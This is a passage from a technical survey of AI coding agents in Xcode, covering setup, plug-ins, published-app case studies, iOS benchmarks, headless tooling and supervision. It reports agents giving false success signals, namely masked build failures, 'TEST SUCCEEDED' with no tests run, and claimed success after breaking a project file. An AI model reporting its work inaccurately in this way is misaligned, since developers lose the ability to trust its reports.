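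Fatbobman instructs the agent to work out which module the current file belongs to and check whether the matching scheme is active. If it isn't, the agent reminds the developer to switch. After the switch, the agent looks for another CLAUDE.md in that module's folder and combines its rules with the project's. The drawback is that the developer has to be at the Mac to change the scheme. Fatbobman doesn't say how often the reminder prevented a mistake, but it takes only a few lines of text.

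### Plug-ins and Apple's documentation

Apple's documentation was thin in February, but Apple didn't hide the folders. In the thread about private models, an Apple product manager pointed to a section on customizing the environments of Codex and Claude Agent. Morgan found that the section hinted at what developers could change without explaining the limits.

The current version is clearer. Apple lists the settings folders for Claude Agent, Codex and Gemini, and confirms that they affect only agents launched in Xcode. It also covers permissions for commands and tools, and the plug-ins that Apple introduced with Xcode 27. Apple still doesn't name the files inside the folders or warn that MCP servers may need absolute paths, so the February guides remain useful for those details.

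A plug-in is a package that can contain skills, MCP servers and subagents, which take over part of a task. To install one, the developer clicks "Add Plug-in" in the Intelligence settings, provides its web address or another source, and chooses which components to include. Apple says the first tools developers could install this way came from GitHub, which hosts code, and Figma, which makes design software.

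If Apple Text came as an Xcode plug-in, Ana would not have to edit a settings file for Xcode. She would probably still have to add the server to Claude Code separately, because Apple describes plug-ins only as additions to Xcode's agents. Agents outside Xcode can use Apple's own skills, though. Van der Lee exports them from Xcode 27 to `~/.agents/skills`, which many of those agents read.

| February workaround | Is it still needed with Xcode 27? |
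|---|---|
| Replacing the bundled agent | Rarely, because Apple now updates the agents more often |
| Linking or copying personal skills | Yes, unless a plug-in includes them |
| Editing a file to add an MCP server | Only if there is no plug-in for it |
| Absolute paths and a written-out PATH | Probably, for servers added by hand |
| Typing `find-skill` to list the skills | No, a slash opens the list |
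| Detecting Xcode in the instruction file | Only if the two agents build the app differently |

### Updates that arrive late or go backward

In its February video, Apple promised that agents would update automatically. Its documentation now says that Xcode does this "if possible", which is closer to what users have experienced.

*Claude Agent reverts to earlier version in Xcode 26.4.1* describes a user who had accepted an update of Claude Agent from version 2.1.59 to 2.1.81. After the user installed a new version of Xcode, Xcode reverted the agent to 2.1.59 and treated that as the latest version.

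A delay in updating an agent can matter even to developers who don't care about having the newest model. *Claude Agent component updates* concerns companies that route their employees' use of Claude through a gateway, a server that handles the connection to Anthropic. The gateway required version 2.1.198 or later of the agent, but Xcode 26.6 and the third beta of Xcode 27 installed 2.1.175, so Claude stopped working in Xcode when a company switched to the gateway. An Apple employee answered that 2.1.198 had been out for only about four business days. Apple was updating the agents more often than before, the employee said, but had to make sure each version was compatible with Xcode.

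That is a fair defense of a delay of a few days, but it is less convincing for the built-in Codex that failed in November, which was far behind the terminal version.

Developers now have two supported alternatives to replacing the program. As Apple explains, they can name a newer model in the agent's configuration file, or use "Add an Agent" in the settings to connect a separate installation that supports the Agent Client Protocol. Both failed for the user with the broken Codex. According to the report on Apple's forum, Codex rejected the newer model, and the separately connected version didn't respond.

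### The risks of replacing a bundled agent

Jabrayilov's link command is out of date because Apple has moved the programs. In the release candidate, they were in `Agents/Versions/26.3`. A user of a later build found Claude in `Agents/claude/2.1.14`, and Xcode 26.5 used a folder named after its build number, `Agents/XcodeVersions/17F42`. A developer who follows the old instructions may create a link that Xcode never opens.

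Xcode also checks the program. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent*, a developer with an Intel Mac, the older kind without Apple's own chips, found that Xcode had downloaded a version of Claude Agent that couldn't run on it. The developer replaced it with the Intel version, but Xcode rejected that with a message about its code signature, the digital mark that identifies a program's maker. With Xcode 26.5, the developer tried again and also changed the checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, that Xcode had stored next to the program, and Claude Agent worked.

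A checksum shows whether a file has changed since the checksum was recorded. A developer who calculates a new checksum from the replacement file loses that protection, so it is important to download the program directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The checksum also makes Jabrayilov's kind of link less attractive, because it would no longer match after Homebrew's next update.

An Apple engineer responded to the Intel workaround in *Xcode 26.5 downloads darwin-arm64 Claude Agent binary on Intel Macs*. The engineer was glad it had worked but warned that things might go wrong whenever someone replaces an agent's program. Agents cope well with small failures, so a developer might not notice that one of Xcode's tools had stopped working. For example, an agent that failed to render a preview could still finish the task, leaving a layout mistake that the preview would have shown.

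An Xcode update can also overwrite the replacement, and the developer then has to repeat the process. On Intel Macs, this affects only Xcode 26, because Xcode 27 doesn't run on them (Tsai, 2026). On newer Macs, developers who have trouble after replacing an agent can try downloading Apple's version again from the Components page. Apple suggested this in *Problems using Anthropic Agent in Xcode 27 beta 2* to a user whose agents seemed to be a mixture of old and new versions.

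## Eight published apps: Blake Crosley's account of strengths and failures

Blake Crosley avoids most of these setup problems by working mainly with Claude Code in a terminal and keeping Xcode's built-in agents for small edits. Crosley has made eight apps with agents and published them all in the App Store. Crosley first published the guide describing this work on 13 April 2026 and last revised it on 25 November.

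| App | What it is | Swift files |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Meditation timer for iPhone, Apple Watch and Apple TV | 63 |
| Banana List | Grocery lists that sync through iCloud | 53 |
| amp97 | Audio visualizer | 41 |
| Water | Tracker for how much water the user drinks | 34 |
| Starfield Destroyer | Space shooter with 99 levels | 32 |
| TappyColor | Color-matching game | 30 |
| Ace Citizenship | Study app with quizzes and its own server | 26 |
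| Reps | Workout log | 14 |

The total of 293 files doesn't include tests. According to Crosley, an agent wrote most of the code, and Crosley reviewed it. The code is private, so other people can try the apps but can't check how much of the code agents wrote.

Crosley estimates that finishing a new feature with agents is three to five times faster in a well-documented project, and perhaps one and a half to two times faster in a project with no documentation or safeguards. Crosley made these estimates from memory, comparing against features Crosley had written alone in the same apps. The later features also had more existing code to build on, so agents may account for only part of the speedup.

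The evidence that documentation matters more than app size is weaker. Crosley says agents work better on Return than on the smaller amp97 because Return has a detailed CLAUDE.md file. But amp97 also has a detailed CLAUDE.md, and it depends on graphics code, which Crosley considers harder for agents however good the documentation is.

### A TV version in three hours

The best result in the guide is the Apple TV version of Return. The app already ran on iPhone and Apple Watch. Crosley wanted a large-screen version that people could control with Apple's remote and that would share settings with the iPhone app.

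The agent read the iPhone timer's code and wrote a TV version, leaving out features that Apple TV doesn't support, such as health data. It replaced the scrolling number wheels, which don't work with the remote, with plus and minus buttons. It also designed buttons that show when they are selected, then built the app and ran its tests in the Apple TV simulator.

Crosley created the TV target in Xcode, added the agent's files to it, set up the permission for sharing settings, and tried the remote on a real Apple TV. The work produced 15 new Swift files in about three hours. Crosley estimated that the agent did 80 percent of the implementation and that it would have taken several days without the agent.

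Three hours is impressive, but this wasn't a new app. As in Troughton-Smith's conversion of SameGame, the agent could check working code to see how the app should behave. Both this case and the failures date from the spring at the latest, since Crosley's case studies were part of the first version of the guide. Newer models might do better at some of the tasks that failed.

### What the agent can check for itself

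Crosley finds agents reliable at building SwiftUI screens, defining data models, writing unit tests, restructuring code and fixing build errors. They do badly at editing the project file, code signing, improving performance, graphics work and judging layout. The feedback an agent gets while it works can explain most of these differences.

Build errors give agents the best feedback. If a file uses Apple's health functions without importing HealthKit, the compiler error identifies the file, line and missing item. Agents need more help when the message doesn't lead to the cause, such as when two modules define types with the same name or the error is in Swift macro-generated code that the agent can't see.

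The same errors also help the agent restructure code. A typical job is to replace an older way of tracking changes in an app's data with the current one, `@Observable`, in every file. As in a conversion to Swift, the agent can check its work against the old code. Crosley reports "near-perfect accuracy" but gives no count of mistakes.

Data models have a similar advantage. In Banana List, an agent added quantities and categories to the grocery items, which meant converting the lists users had already saved. The old model was in the instruction file, and Apple specifies the form such a conversion takes. The agent gave every old item a quantity of one and no category, and its tests passed. Crosley counts this as a success but doesn't mention trying it on a real user's lists, where a mistake could destroy data.

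Crosley found that the prompt "Write tests for TimerManager" produced shallow tests. A better prompt lists the expected results, for example that pausing a paused timer does nothing. The developer then decides what counts as correct, and the agent can check its code against those results.

SwiftUI screens are a mixed case. Many follow the same patterns, so an agent can copy the style of an existing screen. But neither the compiler nor a test of the app's logic will catch a button that is ten pixels out of place. Troughton-Smith and Rambo also had better results with UIKit than with SwiftUI.

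In an experiment with amp97, Crosley asked an agent to make the picture pulse with the energy of the sound. The agent changed a shader, a small program that runs on the graphics chip. The code compiled, but the whole iPhone screen was white because the agent had set the intensity to 3.5 instead of about 0.30. Both are valid numbers, so the compiler reported no error. The agent lowered the value when Crosley told it to, but the rest of its design broke the picture in other ways, and Crosley undid all the changes.

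Agents can now get more visual feedback than that one had. Apple's tools in Xcode 27 can run an app and return a screenshot after each tap, which would probably have caught a completely white screen. Crosley accepts screenshots as proof that a button exists or a label is right, but still reviews every interface change by eye. It is even harder to judge from screenshots whether a moving picture follows the music well.

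Slow code is another problem that a build doesn't reveal. The developer has to measure the app, traditionally in Instruments, which shows the results mostly as graphs. In Xcode 27.2, agents can also read reports of freezes and slow launches from customers' devices, and a command-line tool turns recorded measurements into text. These additions could move performance work closer to the tasks agents do well, but Crosley hasn't tried them.

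Code signing doesn't quite fit the pattern, because a clear error message isn't enough for the agent to fix the problem. The agent gets an error, such as that the app "requires a development team", but the cause may be an expired certificate on the Mac or a device missing from the developer's Apple account. The agent may be unable to see or change either.

Sometimes every check passes because nobody thought of the situation that fails. For Return, an agent wrote code that sends meditation sessions from other devices to the iPhone, which adds them to the user's health records. The code didn't handle the case where the iPhone app starts in the background. Crosley had to name the system notification the code should listen for before the agent got it right.

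### Why the project file breaks

Crosley's firmest rule is that an agent must never edit the project file. In its traditional form, this file ends in .pbxproj and lists an app's parts under long identifiers, which the entries use to refer to each other. A simplified version of the entries for one Swift file looks like this:

```
A1 = { isa = PBXFileReference; path = TVStepper.swift; };
B2 = { isa = PBXBuildFile; fileRef = A1; };
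C3 = { isa = PBXGroup; children = ( A1 ); };
D4 = { isa = PBXSourcesBuildPhase; files = ( B2 ); };
```

The first line records the file, and the second makes it available to a build. The third puts it in a folder in Xcode's sidebar, and the fourth adds it to the files Xcode compiles for a particular target. Real identifiers have 24 characters, and the four entries are usually hundreds of lines apart.

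If an agent omits the last entry, the file appears in the sidebar but Xcode doesn't compile it. A missing bracket is worse, because Xcode can't read the rest of the project file and won't open the project. The agent may still report success because it treats the edit as only saving text.

Crosley says recovery takes 15 to 60 minutes using the project's history in Git, which tracks changes to code. It can be much quicker if the developer saved a version just before the agent started, because one command restores the file. Crosley doesn't describe a particular accident or say how often agents damaged a project, so his guide supports caution but doesn't show how great the risk is.

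The rule also matters less for ordinary new files than it used to. Since Xcode 16, new projects normally use folders that Xcode syncs with the disk, so a Swift file saved in the right folder becomes part of the app without a change to the project file. Crosley's routine of adding each file by hand is mainly useful in older projects. New targets and settings still require changes to the project file.

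### Crosley's hook

An instruction in CLAUDE.md not to touch the project file usually works, but the model can ignore it. Crosley therefore uses a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point in its work. This one runs before the agent edits or writes a file. Reduced to its essentials, it looks like this:

```bash
path=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')
if echo "$path" | grep -qE '\.pbxproj$|xcodeproj/'; then
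  echo "Do not edit the Xcode project." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Claude Code gives the script a description of the edit, and the script's first line extracts the file's path. If the path belongs to the Xcode project, the script prints a message and exits with code 2, which makes Claude Code cancel the edit. The agent receives the message and has to try a different approach. The full version also protects storyboards, Apple's older files for designing screens visually.

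A second hook checks terminal commands, because an agent could otherwise change the file with a text-replacement command. Crosley added it in the November revision, which also changed the hook examples to a format that Claude Code accepts. Hooks copied from an earlier version may not work. Crosley tested the new hooks on sample input, but not in a live Claude Code session.

Crosley acknowledges that the hooks still have gaps. They miss scripts that build the project file's path at runtime, and can miss a command that deletes the whole project package. They don't cover the file tools Apple provides through mcpbridge or the agents in Xcode's sidebar. The terminal hook also blocks some harmless commands, such as those that only display the project file.

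### Changing the project through Xcode

In February, Apple said that agents in Xcode 26.3 could "update project settings", which seems to contradict Crosley's rule, but the difference is in who writes the file. If an agent uses Xcode to add a target, Xcode creates the entries and their identifiers itself, so the agent can't misplace a bracket.

Agents may not always have worked this way in Xcode 26.3. Apple added tools for changing build settings and entitlements in Xcode 27, so earlier agents may have made some of these changes by editing text. In Xcode 27.2, Crosley found tools for creating targets, adding entitlements and changing build settings. Their descriptions include instructions not to edit the project file directly. Apple's file-writing tool also adds new files to the project.

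These tools should prevent the kind of damage Crosley worries about most, as long as the agent uses them, but they don't check whether a change is a good idea. For example, an agent might fix a build error by raising the oldest iOS version the app supports. Xcode will save the setting correctly and the app will build, but customers with older iPhones will stop getting updates. Developers who let agents change settings should therefore still review the changes.

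Xcode 27.2 also has a new JSON project format, .xcproj. It is the default for new projects, and developers can convert old ones. Apple says the format is easier for agents to edit, which is plausible because models are trained on a lot of JSON and the new file is smaller. However, a missing bracket would break the new file just as it would the old one. Apple lists support for the format only in Xcode 27 and later, so a team with someone still on Xcode 26 should probably wait.

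Crosley hasn't used the new tools or the new format for a published app and still adds targets by hand. That is a reasonable choice for someone with eight published apps, but it isn't evidence that Apple's tools are unsafe.

### Mistakes about Xcode's own agents

Crosley's description of the built-in agents in Xcode 26 is much less reliable than the case studies. Four of the limits the guide lists are wrong, at least for Xcode 26.3 and later.

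| Crosley's claim about Xcode 26's agents | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| They don't read the project's instruction file | Fatbobman used CLAUDE.md with Claude Agent in February, and Morgan's AGENTS.md files worked with Codex immediately |
| Developers can't give them MCP servers | Jabrayilov and Fatbobman explained how to do this in February, and Apple now documents it |
| They work only on the current file or selection | In Apple's Landmarks video, Claude Agent searched the project and created three files |
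| They can't pass work to subagents | Anthropic listed subagents among Claude Agent's features in Xcode 26.3 |

Crosley cites Morgan's article as a source on the built-in agents, although it contradicts the guide on instruction files. Perhaps Crosley was thinking of Xcode's older chat assistant, which had many of these limits.

The guide now restricts the list to Xcode 26 and says that Xcode 27 "invalidates most of that list". This correction is incomplete because the limits didn't apply to Xcode 26.3 either. A comparison table in the guide still says that Xcode's agents don't read project instructions and can't use subagents.

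A fifth claim, that the built-in agents don't run hooks, is harder to dismiss. Claude Agent doesn't load hooks from Claude Code's general settings. A hook in Xcode's settings folder might work, since Claude Agent and Claude Code share a harness, but Crosley doesn't report trying it.

These mistakes undermine the guide's advice to use Xcode's agents for quick edits and a terminal for anything that needs a build or changes several files. Crosley now says this advice describes personal habit, not a ranking, and hasn't compared the two on the same task. The eight apps are good evidence that Claude Code can do this work, but they don't show that Claude Agent would have done it worse.

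Practical reasons to prefer the terminal still include hooks and MobileBuildMCP, formerly XcodeBuildMCP, an open-source set of 82 tools for building, testing and debugging apps. MobileBuildMCP accounts for about 90 percent of Crosley's MCP calls, mainly because it works without Xcode running. Apple's server normally needs Xcode, and Crosley once found an agent waiting indefinitely for a hidden copy of Xcode that was stuck on its welcome screen. Crosley uses Apple's tools mostly to search documentation and try out short pieces of Swift.

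Crosley also argues that MCP tools save tokens. By the guide's estimate, reporting a successful build through MCP takes 200 to 500 tokens, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 for raw terminal output. This is a good reason to avoid raw build output, but not Xcode's agents, which have their own build tools.

### Two studies of agents on iOS code

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of agents on iPhone code. It uses 50 features that engineers had already built for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with about 500,000 lines of Swift and Objective-C. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the app. For each feature, agents received a written description, usually with a design, and had to produce the code changes.

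The study tested 22 combinations of agent and model. The agents were Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, and the models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best combinations completed six of the 50 tasks, or 12 percent. The success rate was 18 percent for features that required changes to one or two files and 2 percent for those that required changes to seven or more.

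This looks very different from Crosley's 15-file TV app, but so were the conditions. Crosley knew the app, had written instructions for it and could correct the agent over three hours. In the benchmark, agents typically spent about 15 minutes on a task in a much larger app, and one failed check failed the whole task. The models are also from 2025, so the 12 percent is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

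The scoring also has a serious limitation. Tian and colleagues' tests searched the text of the changes for signs of the right solution, such as a new setting or a change in the expected file, but didn't compile the code or run the app. The tests could pass code that doesn't build and fail a good solution that took an unexpected form.

The most common failure, accounting for 54 percent of the total, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets a company turn on a new feature for some users first. Agents may have been able to write the feature but not known that the company expected a flag. Crosley would put that sort of rule in CLAUDE.md.

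More instructions didn't always help, though. Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 completed five tasks with a basic prompt and two with a long one that listed steps to follow. This is a small reason to doubt Crosley's claim that too much documentation has almost no downside. But a difference of three tasks could easily be chance, and facts about a project may be more useful to an agent than general advice on how to work.

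With Opus 4.5, Cursor completed six tasks, Claude Code four, Codex two and OpenCode one. Tian and colleagues conclude that the agent matters as much as the model, but these numbers are too small to show that. Three runs of Claude Code with the same model completed three, four and three tasks.

In the other study, *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS*, Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 2,901 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude from 193 public projects between May and November 2025. Maintainers accepted 63.7 percent of the changes to iOS apps and 71 percent of those to Android apps. Neither this study nor the benchmark tested Xcode's built-in agents.

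Khan and colleagues suggest that Apple's design rules and development tools may explain the lower rate on iOS, but they didn't test this. Acceptance is also a rough measure of quality. In a sample of ten rejected changes, they found causes such as usage limits and requests that closed automatically after inactivity.

They also sorted the changes by type, which offers a partial check on Crosley's list. On Android, maintainers accepted 88 percent of interface changes but smaller shares of restructuring and build system changes. The build system result fits Crosley's experience. The restructuring result doesn't, perhaps because that category includes larger redesigns as well as mechanical replacements. On iOS, the differences between types were not statistically significant, but with only 547 changes spread over 13 types, the study could have missed a real difference.

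## Driving Xcode from an outside agent: Artem Novichkov's reading list app

Crosley relies on MobileBuildMCP mainly because Apple's server normally needs Xcode to be running. Artem Novichkov, who had published Xcode's system prompts in February, tried a way around this in August 2026. In *Headless Xcode* (2026), he quit Xcode and had Claude Code create a small reading list app, build it, render its previews and check it in the simulator. He used the fifth beta of Xcode 27, which added the `xcrun mcp-server` command to offer Xcode's tools without opening its window.

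### Starting the server

Headless mode, as Novichkov calls it, is off by default. The first of these commands turns it on and the second starts the server:

```
sudo xcrun mcp-server enable
xcrun mcp-server start
```

`sudo` runs a command with administrator rights and normally asks for a password, so an agent can't easily turn the mode on by itself.

Claude Code still connects through mcpbridge, but no longer needs an open Xcode window at the other end. Novichkov registered the connection in the project:

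```
claude mcp add --scope project xcode -- xcrun mcpbridge
```

This saves the settings in a file in the project's folder, so colleagues receive them along with the code. Each colleague still has to approve the connection on their own Mac. Novichkov also set a variable that pointed the agent to the Xcode beta, while the rest of his Mac stayed on the stable version.

He then exported Apple's skills into the project. The command copied ten skills, up from seven in the first beta. Xcode does the copying itself, so its window appeared briefly during the export, the only time it did so in the experiment. This is also why the developer has to give the full path of the destination folder. Otherwise, Xcode may look in the wrong place and the export may fail.

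### Approving the agent and the folder

Claude Code's first request then had to wait for Novichkov to approve two things.

The first was the agent, which the server identifies by its code signature, so another program can't get access just by using the name Claude Code. Once approved, the agent can use every tool the server offers.

The second approval was for the folder. The server prompts for it when the agent tries to open or create something there. It covers every Xcode project inside the folder and lasts until the developer withdraws it, unless they choose the 24-hour option. Novichkov approved only his reading list app's folder. A developer who approves the folder containing all their work gives the agent access to all of it.

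The `--unsafe-always-allow-all-agents` option skips both questions, even though its name mentions only agents. Any program on the Mac can then use Xcode's tools on any project Xcode can reach. On a Mac that builds apps unattended, where nobody can click "Allow", approving the agent and folder once in advance is much safer than using this option.

The stored approvals should also reduce the earlier annoyance of Xcode's repeated permission prompts. In *Reducing the friction of using Xcode’s MCP bridge from external coding agents*, the developer of a small tool called xcodecli complains that these prompts kept interrupting the work, especially after reconnecting or switching agents.

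Both approvals apply only to Xcode's tools. Claude Code can also edit files and run commands with its own tools, which have separate permission settings.

### Checking an app without looking at it

The agent has to run the app to find out whether a button works. Van der Lee (2026) explains in *Xcode 27 MCP* how an agent does this with Xcode 27.1. The agent starts a session with a simulator, has Xcode install and launch the app, and sends a command such as a tap at certain coordinates. Xcode then provides a screenshot, the app's logs and a text file listing everything on the screen, with the exact point to tap for each button.

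In a reading list app, for example, the agent could find "Add Book" in the list of screen elements, tap the coordinates given for it, and check the next list for the new form. This is more reliable than estimating the button's position from a screenshot.

A list doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens than a screenshot, though. For a simple screen, van der Lee got a list of 121 lines, or about 10 KB. That is roughly 2,500 tokens, compared with his estimate of 1,500 for a screenshot. After 20 taps, the lists alone would add about 50,000 tokens to the conversation. Apple tells the main agent to leave these interactions to a subagent, which should keep the lists out of the main conversation.

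Van der Lee found that his own tool, RocketSim, gave the agent about one-seventh as much text after each action. He sells RocketSim, so he has an interest in this comparison, but the size of Apple's list is easy to check.

Novichkov's experiment is good evidence that an agent can get from an empty folder to a running app without using Xcode's window. But a small new app is an easy test of the agent itself, and it gives little evidence of how well the same set-up would handle a large project.

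### From 20 tools to 54

Much of what Novichkov did was impossible in February, even with Xcode open. Cursor's *Xcode* lists the 20 tools in Xcode 26.3, and none of them could tap a button in the simulator.

Apple added most of the missing tools in June. Lemeden (2026), in *What's New in Xcode 27 MCP Bridge*, counted 48 in the first beta, including tools for running an app, controlling the debugger, operating simulators and physical devices, and reading crash reports from customers. But the project still had to be open in Xcode, as Vaughan explained that month, and mcpbridge connected to whichever project was in the frontmost window. Beta 5 removed this requirement. By October, van der Lee counted 54 tools.

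Apple kept the skills export in the final version of Xcode 27. Seelemann (2026), in *Using Xcode 27’s localization skills over MCP*, used it in October and ran into a gap. Apple's translation tools require the agent to load the translation skill first, but the export leaves that skill out. Seelemann found another command that solves the problem:

```
xcrun agent plugin path --plugin-format claude
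```

It prints the location of a plug-in with all of Apple's skills, which Claude Code can load directly. The plug-in also sets up the connection to Xcode and has versions for Codex and Gemini.

It is less certain that `xcrun mcp-server` still exists. Novichkov warned that the commands might change, and van der Lee's instructions for Xcode 27.1 begin with opening the project in Xcode. He may have used the older method, so this doesn't show that Apple removed the new one. A developer can check by running `xcrun mcp-server status`.

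Another command from the betas, `xcodeproj`, makes the Xcode window less necessary for changing a project. It can edit targets, build settings and Swift packages in the new JSON project format, according to Novichkov, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Xcode Projects for the Command Line and Coding Agents*. An agent that uses it doesn't have to edit the project file as text, the practice that Crosley's hook is meant to prevent.

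### XcodeBuildMCP and OpenAI's advice

XcodeBuildMCP is the older name of Crosley's MobileBuildMCP. The tool runs Apple's command-line programs, mainly `xcodebuild` for builds and tests and `simctl` for simulators, and gives the agent a short version of the results. It works with Xcode 16 or later, according to Sentry's *XcodeBuild MCP*, so developers who can't move to Xcode 27 yet can also use it.

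In April, *Codex CLI for Swift and iOS Teams* recommended Apple's server for documentation, previews and ordinary builds, and XcodeBuildMCP for controlling the simulator. That division is out of date because Apple's server can now control the simulator too. XcodeBuildMCP still has useful extras, listed in mcp.directory's *XcodeBuildMCP*, such as giving the simulator a false GPS location, recording a video, and measuring how much of the code the tests run.

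The short results can save far more tokens than Crosley estimated. The developer conorluddy reports that *XC-MCP*, a similar server, reduced the output of one build from 1.67 MB of text, or about 419,000 tokens, to 285 tokens. The two developers' figures probably differ partly because their projects differ and partly because they counted different amounts of the log. An agent that saves the log to a file and reads only the errors will use far fewer than 419,000 tokens.

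In *Build for iOS and macOS*, OpenAI advises developers to start without an MCP server. The developer asks Codex to create a simple SwiftUI app and a script that builds and launches it with `xcodebuild` or with Tuist, a program that generates Xcode projects. OpenAI recommends adding XcodeBuildMCP once Codex is working in a full Xcode project and needs to choose schemes, take screenshots or tap through the app. After each change, Codex should run the smallest check that can show whether the change works, and report which scheme, simulator and checks it used.

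This is sensible for a new app, because every server adds tool descriptions to the conversation. Van der Lee estimates that the descriptions of Apple's 54 tools take up about 20,000 tokens if the agent loads them all at the start. But OpenAI's guide refers to GPT-5.4, so it probably predates Xcode 27, and it doesn't compare XcodeBuildMCP with Apple's newer tools.

### When the command line gives the wrong answer

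In *Claude Code and the iOS Simulator*, Leth (2026) shows what can go wrong when an agent uses `xcodebuild` directly. Leth has made three apps with Claude, two of them released, and based the article on a journal that Claude Code kept over several months.

The error "Unable to find a device" had at least three causes: the requested simulator didn't exist, Apple's simulator service was stuck, or Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts what commands can do, had blocked access to that service. Trying a different simulator, the obvious response, helped only in the first case.

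False successes were worse. Claude Code attached a second command to its builds to print whether they had succeeded, but that command reported its own success instead, so failed builds looked fine on at least four days. On at least five days, Claude Code left the parentheses off a test's name, so `xcodebuild` found no matching test, ran no tests and printed "TEST SUCCEEDED".

Claude made the mistake even though it already had a note about the parentheses. Leth now looks for the individual test's name in the output and uses a hook to stop Claude from attaching other commands to `xcodebuild`.

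Apple's server would probably have prevented some of this, because it has a tool that lists the available tests and its build tool returns errors in a fixed format. It is also slightly faster than xcodebuild. In *Xcode MCP vs xcodebuild*, van der Lee (2026) found that it saved a fixed few seconds per build on a project with 200 targets. This adds up if an agent builds after every small change, but makes little difference to a ten-minute build.

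The command line still has uses that Apple's server doesn't cover. `xcodebuild` can archive an app (package it for release), and neither Cursor's nor Lemeden's list includes a tool for that.

### The simulator pane in Claude Code

MacRumors' *Claude Code Can Now Build and Test iOS Apps in Apple's Simulator* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a simulator pane to Claude Code's Mac app on 21 July. The pane shows the running app next to the conversation. Claude can tap through the app while the developer watches or tries it too. This doesn't require a separate MCP server, but the Mac must still have Xcode installed.

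In MacStories' *Running Simulators Inside Claude Code for Mac*, the writer tried it with a simple word game. Within a few minutes, Claude found a fault in the interface, then fixed it and retested the game at the writer's request. The writer calls this testing limited.

Once the developer has approved a simulated device, Claude can tap, type and take screenshots on it without asking again. Building or launching an app and opening a web address still follow Claude Code's permission settings, because a build can run scripts on the Mac and opening a web address can send data out. The screenshots go to Anthropic, so the company advises against signing in to real accounts on these devices.

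Running tests restarts the simulator, and Leth found that this could cut off Claude's view of the screen in the pane for the rest of the session. Using a different simulator for the tests should avoid that.

| Route | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's server | Previews, documentation search and customers' crash reports | Working without the window needs `mcp-server`, which was new in beta 5 |
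| XcodeBuildMCP | Simulator control with Xcode 16 or later, without its window | No previews or documentation search of its own |
| Plain command line | Nothing extra to install, and it can package an app for release | Long logs, misleading errors and no way to tap a button |
| Claude Code's simulator pane | Developer and agent share a live view of the app | Can't control a physical iPhone |

Developers can combine these routes. Leth, for example, uses the pane to check the app and `xcodebuild` to build and test it.

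### Is there still a reason to open Xcode?

Agents need Xcode's window much less than they did in February. Leth started with Xcode's own agent but stopped using it, at first because its pane was too small and later because Claude Code offered skills, rules and hooks. Leth hasn't checked how much Xcode 27 improved this. By March, Troughton-Smith was already using Xcode only to build and run apps, and an agent using the headless server could do that for him.

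The developer may still need Xcode's window, especially when something goes wrong. According to Lemeden, an outside agent and the window share a debugger session. If the agent pauses the app at a fault, the developer can inspect the app in Xcode instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Performance work is another reason. In *Feature Request*, an August post on Apple's forum, a developer asked Apple to let outside agents build apps, control the simulator, use the debugger and control Instruments. Apple's server could already do the first three, but according to a reply, it couldn't control Instruments.

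Xcode's visual editors are also harder to replace, though they don't always work well. *Xcode 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ron Elemans, who complains that a side panel regularly expands to fill the whole window when he opens a complex storyboard.

These are good reasons to keep Xcode open for some jobs, but not necessarily to run the agent in its sidebar. A developer can run Claude Code in a terminal with the project open in Xcode, as in February, and use both Claude Code's hooks and the shared debugger.

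## How developers supervise the agents

The developer who publishes an app is responsible for its code, wherever the agent runs. Checking that code has become more work as agents run for longer on their own. At Apple's June session for beginners, Nathan, who manages one of the company's Xcode intelligence teams, said that when Apple began adding agents to Xcode, an agent could sometimes work for half an hour. By June, agents could work for an hour and a half or more. A developer who checks the work only when the agent finishes may have a lot to read, and may find that the agent misunderstood the request from the start.

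### Before the agent writes any code

The programming tutorial site AppCoda gives the example of adding a favorites filter to an app that lists cafés. The prompt starts with "/plan" and tells the agent to consider the data model, how the app saves its state and how its screens are structured. The agent finds the relevant files, proposes specific changes and waits for the developer to review them.

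Suppose the app already lets users tap a heart to save a café. The prompt still leaves several decisions to the agent, which the developer could settle in a short specification:

```
- Show only the cafés the user has marked with a heart.
- The filter and the search field work together.
- The filter is off whenever the app starts.
- If there are no favorites, explain how to add one.
- Don't change how the app saves favorites.
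```

One of the Apple engineers writes such documents together with the agent and revises them until they match what the engineer wants. Another suggestion from the session was to have the agent list all its assumptions first. If the café app also has star ratings, for example, the agent might assume that "favorites" means cafés with five stars. A developer can easily correct that in one line of a plan but is much more likely to miss it in finished code.

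Planning can also help when the developer hasn't decided what to build. In Apple's workout demonstration, Maxwell wasn't sure which statistics he wanted. While the agent was still planning, he asked it for ideas, then chose a summary and a breakdown by exercise from the options it offered. The finished plan was ordinary text, so he could have edited it before approving it.

According to Apple's documentation, Xcode 27 also enters plan mode automatically when a developer asks for a plan, and developers can leave it with a slash command. The agent may not follow an approved plan, since a failed build may lead it to try something else, so keeping the plan to compare with the result is useful.

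Developers who want more control can write part of the code themselves. One engineer declares the main types, adds comments where the rest should go and lets the agent fill in the gaps. For the café filter, a single line would settle a lot:

```swift
func visibleCafes(from cafes: [Cafe], favoritesOnly: Bool, search: String) -> [Cafe]
```

The function takes the full list of cafés and returns the ones to show. It keeps the filtering out of the screen's code, where Gui Rambo found that models tend to put too much of an app's logic. A test can also call the function without opening the app.

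The engineers recommended that experienced developers who are new to agents start with small bugs and other tasks they already know how to do, so they can compare the agent's solution with the one they would have written. This is good advice, but a few successes with small tasks are weak evidence of how an agent will do on large ones. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, agents did far worse on features that involved many files.

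### While the agent works

The transcript shows the agent's messages and tool calls as they happen. If the agent in the café example starts writing a new file for storing favorites, which the specification rules out, the developer can click Stop and correct the agent before it builds on that file. Apple's manual describes a toolbar button that spins while the agent works and shows a warning icon when the agent needs an answer, so the developer can do something else in the meantime.

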